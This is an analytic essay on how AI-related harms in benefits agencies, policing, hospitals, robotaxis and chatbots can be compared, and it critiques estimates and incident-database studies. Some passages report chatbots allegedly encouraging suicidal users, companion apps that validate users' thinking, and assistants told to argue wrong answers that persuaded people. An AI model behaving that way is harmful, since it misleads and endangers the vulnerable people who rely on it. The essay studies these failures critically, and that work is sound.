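Mengesha and colleagues estimate the number of poor responses by applying error rates from OpenAI's tests to all conversations about suicide. OpenAI says it chose test examples that were likely to produce bad answers, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The true number of poor responses is therefore probably well below the estimates of 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

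If the test cases overstate the failure rate by the same factor in both years, the proportional fall is unaffected. For example, if ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test cases, the rates would be 6% and 3.3%. For real conversations, OpenAI estimates a 65% reduction, which supports the last part of the fall because it is close to the assumed 60% drop, from 20% to 8%.

The earlier drop, from 60% to 20%, matters more but has weaker support. OpenAI published some results only as charts or relative changes, so the researchers had to make assumptions to combine them, and other assumptions give very different results. The October version failed 9% of the automated test, and clinicians found 52% fewer poor responses from it than from GPT-4o. If both results were on the same scale, GPT-4o would have failed about 19% of the time, not 60%, and the August version of GPT-5, at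 23%, would have done slightly worse than GPT-4o.

With those rates, the yearly failure rate would have fallen only from 19% to about 16%, and the number of poor responses would have risen from about 750,000 to 2 million. The same simulation would then give "unclassifiable" a weight of about 80%. This alternative is no more reliable than the original, because the clinicians and the automated grader judged different sets of conversations. But it shows that the finding of a large improvement between 2024 and 2025 depends heavily on one uncertain number, GPT-4o's failure rate. GPT-4o is also the model at issue in the San Francisco lawsuits.

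The exposure figures have problems too. The estimate of 243 million weekly users is almost as high as the same paper's figure for American adults who use the internet, 249 million. Some users are teenagers, but the estimate probably also counts many people two or three times because they use several chatbots. The figure of 12 million conversations in 2025 is a sum of weekly counts, so someone who mentioned suicide every week for a year would count as 52 conversations. The total could therefore have come from far fewer people.

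ChatGPT's rates may not apply to other chatbots. The assumption that they do became more important over the two years, because OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to about 60% while the estimate of total use grew. As of May 2026, Google had not released comparable figures for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. If other companies improved their chatbots more slowly than OpenAI did, the estimated failure rate for 2025 is too low.

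Most importantly, these figures count poor responses, not injuries. In the simple model of harm, they estimate the chance of an error but not the chance that a user acts on it. A chatbot that fails to mention a helpline and one that encourages someone to die each count as one poor response. Most people who receive a poor response probably come to no physical harm, though nobody has measured how many are harmed. The AI Incident Database misses so many cases that dividing its six individual cases by 4 million poor responses gives a meaningless risk estimate of about one in 670,000.

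### Teenagers, companion apps and long conversations

An average over all users can hide a group for whom the product is much more dangerous, just as an average over all roads can hide a dangerous type of road. Mengesha and colleagues say that most of the high-profile suicides in which chatbots allegedly played a part involve teenagers. Adults are also at risk, since three of the five people whose deaths the California motion describes were over 20.

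Teenagers also use different products. In a spring 2025 survey, 52% of American teenagers said they regularly used AI companions, systems that hold personal conversations, and 12% said they did so for emotional support. Character.AI had 45 million monthly users in 2025, far fewer than ChatGPT. But companion apps tend to agree with users and validate their thinking, which is risky when a user is thinking about suicide. If companion apps did not improve in 2025, their failures would barely affect an average that ChatGPT dominates.

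OpenAI has since separated younger users more clearly by introducing ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This changes the deployment context as well as the software, because a parent may now notice a problem that the chatbot misses. But the safeguards can help only if OpenAI knows which users are teenagers, and the states accuse it of failing to check properly.

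Conversation length also matters. Many people in the best-known cases had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, and older models became less reliable as conversations went on. OpenAI says its latest models as of October 2025 stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. Counting conversations gives a single exchange the same weight as months of daily contact, so it probably understates the exposure of the users who rely on chatbots most.

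### Harm avoided

Some users may be safer because of chatbots. Someone who would never call a helpline might confide in ChatGPT, and a good answer could persuade them to seek help. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis would subtract the harm that chatbots prevent, but they do not attempt this in their estimate. They count the roughly 8 million acceptable conversations in 2025 only as exposure, even if some of them helped.

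In an October 2025 survey, 35% of American adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. This shows high demand but is weak evidence of benefit, because people may return to a chatbot that comforts them without getting any better. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to follow similar people with and without access to a chatbot, and find out whether those without one called a helpline, talked to a friend or told nobody.

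## Methods for comparing cases from different sectors

A wrongful arrest, an unlawful debt and a missed case of sepsis have no common unit of harm. Political scientists and accident investigators have developed methods for finding causes that such different cases share. Comparing the size of the harms is a separate problem, and a poorly chosen scale can determine the ranking regardless of the evidence.

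### Agreement and difference

The philosopher John Stuart Mill described two of the oldest methods in 1843. In his method of agreement, the researcher takes several cases that had the same outcome and looks for the only circumstance they share. In his method of difference, the researcher compares a case that had the outcome with one that did not. If the two differ in only one respect, that difference is the cause, or an essential part of it. The most-different design builds on the method of agreement, and the most-similar design on the method of difference.

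The three benefits scandals suit the method of agreement.

| | Australia | Netherlands | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Simple division | Risk scores | Comparison of records |
| Official reviewed the case first | Often not | Yes | Often not |
| Person had to disprove the agency's suspicion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agency could collect before an independent review | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This method rules out the type of software as the cause, because it varied across the cases. It also rules out the lack of human review, because Dutch officials did review applications. The burden of proof and early collection remain as possible causes, and the method cannot show which of them mattered. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Research method* (2017) describes the same problem with the Russian Revolution. Russia had both a backward rural economy and an ideologically driven revolutionary movement, so that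 case alone cannot show which mattered.

Mill's method of difference compares cases that differ in only one respect, and the sepsis model only partly fits it. The same tuned version ranked patients better in Massachusetts emergency departments than in intensive care, so the software cannot explain the gap. But the patients differed in age, illness and treatment. The city streets and freeways in the Waymo case also differ in several ways, including speed and the layout of roadworks.

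*Small N's and big conclusions* (Lieberson, 1991) argues that researchers who apply Mill's methods to a few cases have to make four assumptions, which seldom hold in social life. The five sectors provide a counterexample to each:

- Chance plays no part. Several Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes without hitting anyone.
- Researchers measure everything correctly. American police do not always disclose a face search, so a researcher could easily put an arrest in the wrong group.
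- The outcome has only one cause. Staff can miss a case of sepsis because the model gave a low score or because they ignored a high one.
- Causes do not interact. Being selected for review did far more damage in the Netherlands because a small fault could cost a family a whole year's benefit.

A comparison of only two cases can miss a real difference by chance. In the invented example of 200 benefit agencies, 25% of those without an official check failed, compared with 3.6% of those with one. If a researcher picked one agency of each kind at random, there would be a 72% chance that neither had failed. There would be only a 24% chance that just the agency without the check had failed, and about a 3% chance that just the agency with it had.

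Mill's logic would also rule out the missing check as a cause, because five agencies failed despite having one. *Quality Meets Quantity* (Sekhon 2004) recommends comparing probabilities instead, and 25% against 3.6% is a large difference. Sekhon applies this approach to Geddes, who had used a wider set of countries to dispute the claim that foreign threats cause social revolutions. Geddes's data show that a threat doesn't always lead to revolution and that revolution can occur without one, but they support the weaker claim that a threat makes revolution more likely. Mill himself ridiculed people who applied methods like his to "the affairs of nations".

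### Combinations of causes

Qualitative comparative analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in the 1980s, allows for several causes and for causes that work only in combination. The researcher decides whether each case has or lacks certain conditions and lists the results in a truth table. This example uses three conditions.

| Case | No effective check | Penalty possible before an appeal | Physical danger | Serious harm |
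|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three benefits scandals and Robert Dillon's arrest | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A wrong face match that a British officer discards | No | Yes | No | No |
| A false sepsis alarm that a nurse dismisses | No | No | Yes | No |
| The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The two taxi rows contradict each other, since the same conditions led to different outcomes. Either the table leaves out a condition, such as whether anyone was in the way, or the outcomes differed by chance. A cautious researcher might treat this combination of conditions as dangerous anyway.

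The next step is to simplify. If two combinations have the same outcome and differ in only one condition, the researcher can drop that condition. No case in the table has all three conditions. If the researcher assumes that such a case would also end in serious harm, it differs from the benefits row only in physical danger and from the Cruise row only in the possible penalty. Dropping each of these in turn gives a short formula:

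serious harm = no effective check AND (penalty before an appeal OR physical danger)

The formula is plausible but unproven, because anyone who picks the conditions after learning the outcomes can usually find a formula that fits. These cases cover four of the eight possible combinations of three conditions, and five conditions would have 32. The comparison omits the chatbot lawsuits because no court has decided whether the chatbot caused the deaths.

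The result also depends on coding decisions that other researchers could dispute. Dutch officials reviewed the applications that the model selected, so another researcher might code the Netherlands as having a check. The Dutch case would then have the same conditions as the discarded face match but the opposite outcome. A later version of the method, which uses "fuzzy logic", allows degrees between 0 and 1, so the researcher could code the Dutch review as 0.3 of an effective check. This makes the coding less crude, but the researcher still has to justify the value. A symposium in the Comparative Politics Newsletter (1998) includes an argument that fuzzy logic is better than statistics for identifying sufficient causes.

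### Four tests for one explanation

Researchers use process tracing to look for evidence of how a single harm came about. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests, which differ in whether an explanation has to pass them and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

They can be tried on a disputed claim from the Dutch affair, which is that the benefits office reclaimed a certain family's money because the risk model had selected the family. The rival explanation is that officials chose the family for another reason, such as suspicion of its childminding agency. The percentages below are invented, and the example assumes that both explanations are equally likely at the start.

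| Test | Evidence | Chance of finding it if the model chose the family | Chance if officials did | Probability of the claim if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The parent was not a Dutch citizen | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | The review began after the model came into use in April 2013 | 100% | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| Smoking gun | A surviving list shows the model selected the family just before the review | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |
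| Doubly decisive | A complete file gives the model as the only reason for the review | 99% | 1% | 99% | 1% |

Failing a hoop test rules out an explanation, but passing one proves little, because many reviews after April 2013 could have had other causes. A smoking gun is strong evidence for an explanation, but its absence is much weaker evidence against it, since the office may have lost the list.

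The mother's case in the Hague court is a real example of a hoop test. If the office first took money from her in 2007, the model cannot have started her debts, although it could have contributed to later ones.

Doubly decisive evidence would be ideal, but evaluators rarely have it, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods. Collier's 2019 addendum adds that rival explanations can both be true. For example, the model may have selected a family that the harsh recovery rules then ruined, so proving that the model selected the family would not rule out harm from the rules.

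The same tests work in other sectors, where the records are often better. Hospital software records when a sepsis alert fired and when a doctor ordered antibiotics, and an alert cannot have prompted an order made an hour before it. In the case of Kimberlee Williams, the email that named her after a face search is close to smoking-gun evidence of how police came to suspect her.

### Mapping failures of control

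Accident investigators often ask who could have prevented a loss, and why they did not. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on incomplete assumptions about what causes accidents. Leveson's alternative, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), uses the accident model from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, which treats safety as a matter of control.

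The investigator first draws the control structure, from the person or machine nearest the harm up to managers and regulators. For each controller, the investigator asks what it was supposed to prevent, what it could do, what information it had and why its decision seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, the investigator looks for problems between controllers, such as a warning that never arrived.

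AcciMap, which the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen developed in the 1990s, is a similar method that uses a different diagram. The diagram has government at the top, then regulators, companies, managers and staff, with equipment at the bottom. Arrows show how decisions at one level affected the levels below. The table applies the idea shared by both methods to the five sectors.

| | Closest to the harm | The organisation | Outside control |
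|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model, version 1 | Staff could dismiss an alert but would not see a missed case | Hospitals chose their own thresholds | A critical outside study came three years after release |
| Dillon's arrest | A witness picked the face the software had picked | Police left contrary evidence out of the application | A judge approved the warrant |
| Robodebt | Often nobody checked the debt | The agency continued with an unlawful method | A tribunal cancelled single debts |
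| Cruise crash | The car misread the collision and pulled over | Staff did not mention the dragging | Regulators got an incomplete account |
| ChatGPT | A user in crisis had to judge the answer | Older models became less reliable in long conversations | Lawsuits followed deaths |

The comparison separates a lack of information from a lack of power, two problems that can look alike from the outside. The judge in Dillon's case lacked facts that the police had, and Cruise's regulators lacked facts that the company had. The British data protection regulator was in the same position with the biased face search. Australia's tribunal had the facts, but it could cancel only the debt before it. A duty to disclose information would have helped the judge and the regulators but done little for the tribunal.

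These methods also suit harms that are not usually called accidents. MIT PSAS, a research partnership on system safety, lists a 2025 master's thesis by Braden Brower that applies CAST to suicides and substance abuse among sailors during the overhaul of an American aircraft carrier. A similar study of a chatbot company could cover staffing and product deadlines as well as the chatbot's conversations with users.

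But both methods start from a loss, so they share the weakness of studying only failures. An investigator who looks hard enough will find imperfect managers and poor communication in almost any organisation, including those that have never had an accident. The map also has no numbers, so it cannot show which flaws mattered most.

### Putting unlike harms on common scales

The simplest way to compare harms across sectors is to rate each one on several separate scales. Paeth and colleagues cite an OECD report that lists severity and reversibility among the possible dimensions of harm. The number of people affected and the time taken to detect the harm are also useful.

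| | Severity for one person | Reversibility | People affected | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A debt of roughly A$4,000 on average | Money yes, distress no | More than 400,000 | Over four years until the government conceded |
| Dillon's arrest | A night in jail and months of prosecution | Partial; the police photograph is still online | 1 | Months until prosecutors dropped the charges |
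| Cruise crash | Dragged about 20 feet | Depends on the injuries | 1 | 22 days until California suspended Cruise |
| Cases missed by sepsis model, version 1 | Possible delay in treatment, which can be fatal | None after a death | Unknown | Three years from release to the Michigan study |
| Chatbot lawsuits | Alleged deaths | None | Five deaths in eight California cases | Unknown |

A reviewer could turn such a table into a single score. Suppose the reviewer rates two invented cases from 1 to 5 on each scale, where 5 is the worst.

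| | Severity | Irreversibility | People affected | Slow detection | Total | Total with severity counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person wrongly imprisoned for years | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 17 |
| A small overcharge to 400,000 people | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 15 |

The overcharge ranks as worse when all the ratings count equally, but the imprisonment ranks as worse when severity counts double, even though the facts of both cases are the same. Adding the ratings also implies that each step on every scale is worth the same, so detecting an overcharge a little sooner would offset the difference between a serious injury and a death. The rating for people affected may also rise by just one point whether the number of victims goes from one to a hundred or from 10,000 to a million.

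A safer rule is to call one case worse only if it is at least as bad on every scale and worse on at least one. This leaves many pairs unranked, including the two above. People who still need a ranking, perhaps to divide a safety budget, should publish the weight they give each scale so that others can dispute it.

Separate scales still require judgement. Paeth and colleagues describe a classification that distinguishes tangible harm, such as an injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which usually cannot be observed directly and often depends on social norms. An example is people avoiding demonstrations, as the Vienna protester described. The people applying the classification disagreed less after repeated work on definitions and examples, but some disagreement remained, partly because their cultural and personal experience differed.

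### Three studies across sectors

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) compares 40 algorithms from different sectors that critics wanted organisations to abandon. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them and were still using the other 16, so the study includes negative cases. The researchers built a timeline for each case and found six common phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death.

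They also identified seven factors that seemed to affect whether an algorithm was dropped, and how quickly. Consumer products were dropped faster than systems governments used on people who might not know about them. A stand-alone chatbot was easier to drop than software that other procedures relied on, which fits Michigan's continued use of MiDAS after the scandal. Publicity often mattered. Oregon decided to stop using a child welfare tool two weeks after an Associated Press story, following a four-year pilot. Court cases took much longer, and one in Idaho required 2,000 hours of lawyers' time.

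Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documents, so their sample probably overstates the role of publicity. They also counted each product once. They classified PredPol, a crime prediction program used by dozens of American police departments, as abandoned because at least one department dropped it. For research on context, the most informative comparison would be between the departments that dropped PredPol and those that kept it.

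Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, analysed 774 cases to find warning signs that developers could spot before building a system. Of these, 261 were cases of harm, 64 were widely used applications such as voice assistants, and 449 were industry case studies. The researchers started with 478 harm cases and merged those with similar causes and outcomes, even across organisations. Merging avoids repetition, but it removes differences between organisations and makes it impossible to say how common a type of failure is.

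The team settled on seven grids, each with two scales. One plots the severity of errors against the model's expected performance, and another plots how easy errors are to detect against how much work it takes to correct them. This keeps the dimensions separate, so a music app that often suggests the wrong song does not get the same score as a machine that rarely injures someone. Five researchers resolved disagreements through discussion and published no measure of how often they agreed.

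The paired examples from Saxena and colleagues are more useful for studying context. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used two models that predict from public records whether a child will enter foster care. One helps staff decide whether to investigate a family, and the other helps the county offer support to parents of newborns. A false alarm from the first can lead to an unwanted investigation, while one from the second leads to an offer that parents can decline. This is close to a most-similar comparison because the county and type of data are the same. However, Saxena and colleagues judged the risks themselves and did not measure the harm from each model.

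The fraud detection tools that Thomson Reuters sells to banks and benefit agencies are a weaker pair to compare. At a bank, a professional can review a frozen transaction, whereas the benefits tool could automatically deny or suspend a claim. But the company acquired the benefits tool from elsewhere, and that tool uses different and less reliable data, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in harm comes from the setting.

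Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, compared similar incidents that did and did not receive a public response. They used 962 records from the AI Incident Database, 48 of which editors had tagged as having a response. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in 33% of those with a response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the total and 29% of those with a response.

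The 33% represents about 16 incidents, and 45% would have been about 22, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The deepfake difference is too large for that. However, the tag was supposed to mark official statements from developers or deployers, and only 5 of the 163 tagged reports met that definition. Many of the others recorded reactions from victims, campaigners or politicians. The finding therefore shows that anonymous deepfakes provoke a public outcry, not that anyone takes responsibility for them.

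Richards and colleagues also contrast Microsoft's responses to two incidents. The company published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but when another of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened an investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues suggest that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users do. That may be true, but the incidents also involved different products and different kinds of damage, which could explain the different responses.

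### How coding can build in a result

For *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database. They kept the 1,123 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to the oversight of deployed systems. Removing malicious misuse and pure misinformation left 568, and two rounds of manual review left 480.

Organisations had detected only 24 of these incidents through their own monitoring, while journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders had found the other 456. The researchers assessed whether each incident showed compliance with Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. They rated 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) as fully or partly compliant, compared with 24 of the other 456 (5.3%).

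The gap in compliance between companies that found the problem themselves and companies that did not is partly built into the method. The paper's coding table lists the detection method and keywords about monitoring as the evidence for Article 72, so finding the problem itself counted towards showing that a company monitored the system.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that true compliance was 5.3% in both groups, but the coding also counted 87% of the remaining internally detected incidents as compliant only because of how the company had found them. The measured compliance rate in that group would be about 88%, even with no real difference between the groups. The paper does not report how much weight the detection method had in the coding, so readers can't tell how much of the gap is circular. Its statistical test rules out chance as the explanation for the gap, but not circular coding.

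Mumtaz and colleagues found a smaller gap, 95.8% against 58.1%, using a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency. They treat this as support for the first result. But the NIST rating also includes evidence of monitoring, and by both measures about 45 of the 480 incidents showed such evidence, so the two results probably rely on much of the same information.

They acknowledge other weaknesses. The internally detected group is small, companies that monitor their systems may be better run in general, and the database probably misses problems that companies fix quietly. They also describe the comparison as an association, not proof of cause. They still suggest that monitoring could raise compliance with the AI Act from below 10% to above 85%, but the circular coding makes that projection unreliable.

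The study also treated missing information inconsistently. It rated 77.1% of incidents as non-compliant with Article 72 of the AI Act because the reports contained no evidence of monitoring. Most of these reports are news articles, and a journalist covering a wrongful arrest has little reason to describe a software company's internal checks. The study had a separate category for insufficient evidence, where it placed 92.2% of the relevant incidents under European data protection law but only about 13% under Article 72. This difference is largely why the AI Act appears to have a much worse record than data protection law.

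The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and its duties apply in stages after that, so a company could not have broken the Act in 2021. Article 72 also covers only providers of high-risk systems within the Act's scope, but the percentages are based on all 480 incidents, including American ones. The percentages can at most show how often public reports mention the kind of monitoring that the Act requires.

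Finally, the coding was automated, and the paper gives no measure of agreement with human experts. Raw agreement would not be enough, because two people who both answer "no" most of the time will agree often by luck. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers each find evidence of monitoring in 10 of 100 incidents, and they agree on 88 of the 100. If they had answered at random at those rates, they would have agreed on about 82. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or only 0.33, despite the 88% agreement. The kappa for MIT's two reviewers on severity was about as low.

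In a fairer test, reviewers who did not know who had found the problem would use company documents from before each incident to establish whether monitoring existed. The test would leave out incidents from before the law applied and report unknown cases separately. Researchers would probably have far fewer than 480 incidents to work with, because most companies do not publish such documents.

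## How far the harm depends on the deployment context

The claim that harm depends on deployment context is worth testing only if evidence could contradict it. If context means everything except the software, the claim is true by definition, because no program causes harm without people who use it or are affected by it. A researcher can test a narrower claim by naming one feature of the context in advance, changing that feature while keeping the system the same, and checking whether the harm changes. The reverse test changes the software and keeps the context the same.

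Even with perfect results from both tests, nobody could attribute a share of the harm, such as 70%, to context, because the simple model of harm multiplies the chance of an error by the chance that someone acts on it. This table gives invented numbers of harmful actions per 1,000 uses.

| | Staff act on half of all errors | Staff act on one error in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Old software, 40 errors per 1,000 uses | 20 | 2 |
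| New software, 10 errors per 1,000 uses | 5 | 0.5 |

How much context matters can be judged only for a stated range of contexts and a stated range of systems. Stricter checks cut the harm by a factor of ten and the new software cuts it by a factor of four, but if the new software made only one error in 1,000 uses, it would cut the harm by a factor of 40. The 20 harmful actions in the first cell cannot be divided into a software share and a staff share, just as a rectangle's area cannot be divided into parts due to its width and its height. Researchers who disagree about context often have different ranges in mind.

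### Safety as a property of a system in use

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that fairness is a property of a court or a workplace, not of the software used there. Their main example is a risk score that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Suppose the tool flags 30% of defendants in each of two groups, as its developer promised. If a judge detains everyone flagged in one group, half of those flagged in the other, and no one else, the court detains 30% of the first group and 15% of the second. The developer therefore can't promise much about detention rates without knowing how judges respond to the scores.

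They also warn against moving software between settings. Programmers value reusable code, and a program that sorts people into two groups looks much the same whether it screens job applicants or defendants. When a hiring program wrongly rejects a candidate, that person loses the chance at the job, while wrongly passing one makes a little extra work for the employer. In criminal justice, the opposite mistake may be worse, because a person wrongly called dangerous can stay in jail. Even a tool suited to one court may not suit another.

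Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a similar argument about misuse. A phishing email may contain only an ordinary message about a deadline and a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as in email scanners.

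Their essay supports the wider claim about context less than its title suggests. They say the argument is weaker for accidents and bias, and that studying the model makes sense when the problem is bad medical or legal advice. They also make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, says that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings. The reply is about where to put a remedy, which can differ from where the problem began. For example, a hospital can add a human check to catch errors by inaccurate software, and a developer can make software harder for careless users to misuse.

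The essay's premise is also dated, because many AI systems now open documents, use other software and remember earlier sessions, as Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. A model that can follow the link in an email has more context than one that only writes the email, although an attacker can still withhold the link.

Two recent studies come closer to a real test. The first, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 people on ten medical scenarios, with help from either a language model or any source they liked. Working alone, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the comparison group. Since the models had not changed, most of their ability must have been lost in the conversations.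 The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old. A newer model might ask better questions, in which case better software would solve what looks like a problem of deployment context.

The other study, *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), collected three chatbots' answers to questions about health and money. Another AI model then rated the safety of each answer, both with and without seeing a description of the person asking. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with low incomes, chronic illness and little support, the same answers scored about 5 out of 7 without the description and 3 with it. Including up to five personal details in the question did not close the gap.

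This design holds the answer fixed and changes one named feature, but it measures an opinion about harm rather than actual harm. Professionals invented the users, and the researchers did not formally check the AI model's ratings against human ones. A model given a description of poverty and illness may lower its score partly because the description sounds worrying.

### Products that do not work

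Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that debates about AI ethics often skip the simpler question of whether the product works. On this view, a company that blames its customers' circumstances for a failure may be excusing a product that would have failed anywhere.

One of their examples is a British investigation of cheating in English language tests. The testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. The Home Office started cancelling visas before it had an expert opinion on the evidence, and 3,600 of the 12,500 people who appealed won their cases.

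Raji and colleagues sort such failures into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do. Impossible tasks most clearly challenge explanations based on context. For example, nobody has accurate records of where and when all crimes occur, so software that learns from police records cannot reliably predict crime in any city. More careful officers might reduce the damage but would not make the predictions reliable.

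The other groups are less clear-cut. In one year, police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their face searches. Raji and colleagues count this as a product failure because the designers could have planned for bad photographs, for instance by adding a warning. They also count the lack of a working appeals process as a missing safety feature. Selbst and colleagues would attribute both problems to the surrounding system. The researchers could agree on the facts and still disagree about who should have prevented the harm.

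Their evidence cannot show how common broken products are, because they selected only cases that support their position. They started with more than 800 cases in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI controversies, and kept the 283 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm.

Tests that change the software but keep the context the same provide better evidence. On the same test photographs, the British police's replacement face recognition algorithm could avoid the errors and ethnic gaps of the old one. Version 2 of the sepsis model outperformed version 1 at all four health systems. In both cases, buying better software would have reduced errors.

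Looking for a setting where the same version works well also helps show whether blaming the context is only an excuse. Version 1 of the sepsis model ranked patients fairly well at its best site and little better than chance at its worst, so the setting mattered. That does not excuse selling it to hospitals where nobody had tested it. No comparable success is known for MiDAS's automated fraud findings.

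### Failures that every system shares

Someone wrongly rejected by one employer's software can apply elsewhere, but this does not help if every employer's software makes the same mistake. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues call it a systemic failure when every available system gets the same person or item wrong (*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, 2023). They looked for such failures in commercial products that recognise emotions in faces, understand spoken commands or judge whether a text is positive. They compared three products for each task, using 11 datasets and results from 2020 to 2022. The audit they drew on covered 1.7 million data points, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023).

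If the three products' errors were unrelated, the chance that all three were wrong would be their error rates multiplied together. The table compares that figure with the actual results for one dataset from each task.

| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three products | All three wrong, if errors were unrelated | All three wrong, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
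| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Positive or negative text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Improvements seldom reached the people or items that every product failed. When one product improved, on average only 10% of the improvement was on items that both of the others also got wrong, although these made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's product corrected 78 WAIMAI texts that all three had misjudged, but began to misjudge 78 others that the other two already misjudged.

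The products might fail together because they share training data or components, or because some items are hard for any system. Difficulty alone can have a large effect. Suppose three unrelated systems each make errors on 20% of items overall, but on 70% of the hardest quarter and about 3% of the rest. All three would be wrong on 8.6% of items, compared with 0.8% if every item were equally difficult. Toups and colleagues found that a pattern roughly like this would fit their data, but they considered such large differences in difficulty extreme. They could not test the effect of shared components because the companies had not disclosed how they built the products.

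Human experts also tend to fail on the same cases. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists were right or wrong together more often than they would have been if their judgements were unrelated, and this tendency was stronger than for two AI models. Only the models showed a racial pattern. On the darkest skin, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated, while on the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. A second opinion from another model may therefore be least useful to patients with the darkest skin.

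Language models share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies. Difficulty alone cannot easily explain why models choose the same wrong answer, because a hard question usually has several wrong answers, though one may be especially tempting.

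The consequences could be serious in hiring. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose between pairs of invented job applicants. Before the final training that teaches models to follow instructions and give useful answers, all ten rejected the same 5.6% of applicants. Afterwards they all rejected the same 17.3%, and the figure ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. The models had become better at recognising qualifications but 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants.

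Universal rejection is not always an error. If 20 firms ranked the same applicants perfectly for the same job and each interviewed the top quarter, they would all reject the same 75%. The gaps between demographic groups are more troubling because applicants across the groups had the same qualifications. Still, these results come from simulations with fairly small models, not from real hiring decisions.

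Context still matters when systems share failures, because the harm then depends more on whether people have an alternative. A customer whom three voice assistants misunderstand can often type instead, but someone whom every employer rejects may have no income. People who receive benefits usually deal with a single agency, so one faulty system can shut them out as completely as 20 systems that share a fault. A shared model can also fail differently in different places, as version 1 of the sepsis model did.

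### When people follow a wrong answer

The second factor in the model of harm, the chance that someone acts on an error, is hard to measure in police stations or benefit offices, but experiments can isolate it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so they could make it always right, always wrong or right half the time.

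An assistant with a record of being wrong persuaded participants 21% of the time when they learned the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time when they did not. Without that feedback, a consistently accurate assistant was no more persuasive. The comparison isolates the effect of context because only the feedback changed, while the assistant's accuracy stayed the same. However, the harm was trivial, and participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on because students found the questions hard, whereas a nurse judging a sepsis alert has much more.

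People also reject good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was correct in 75% of trials. They overrode about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they were slightly able to tell the two apart. But because correct advice was three times as common, they overrode it in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always agreed, but their overrides reduced this to 64% at best. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the advice but did not make them better at recognising errors.

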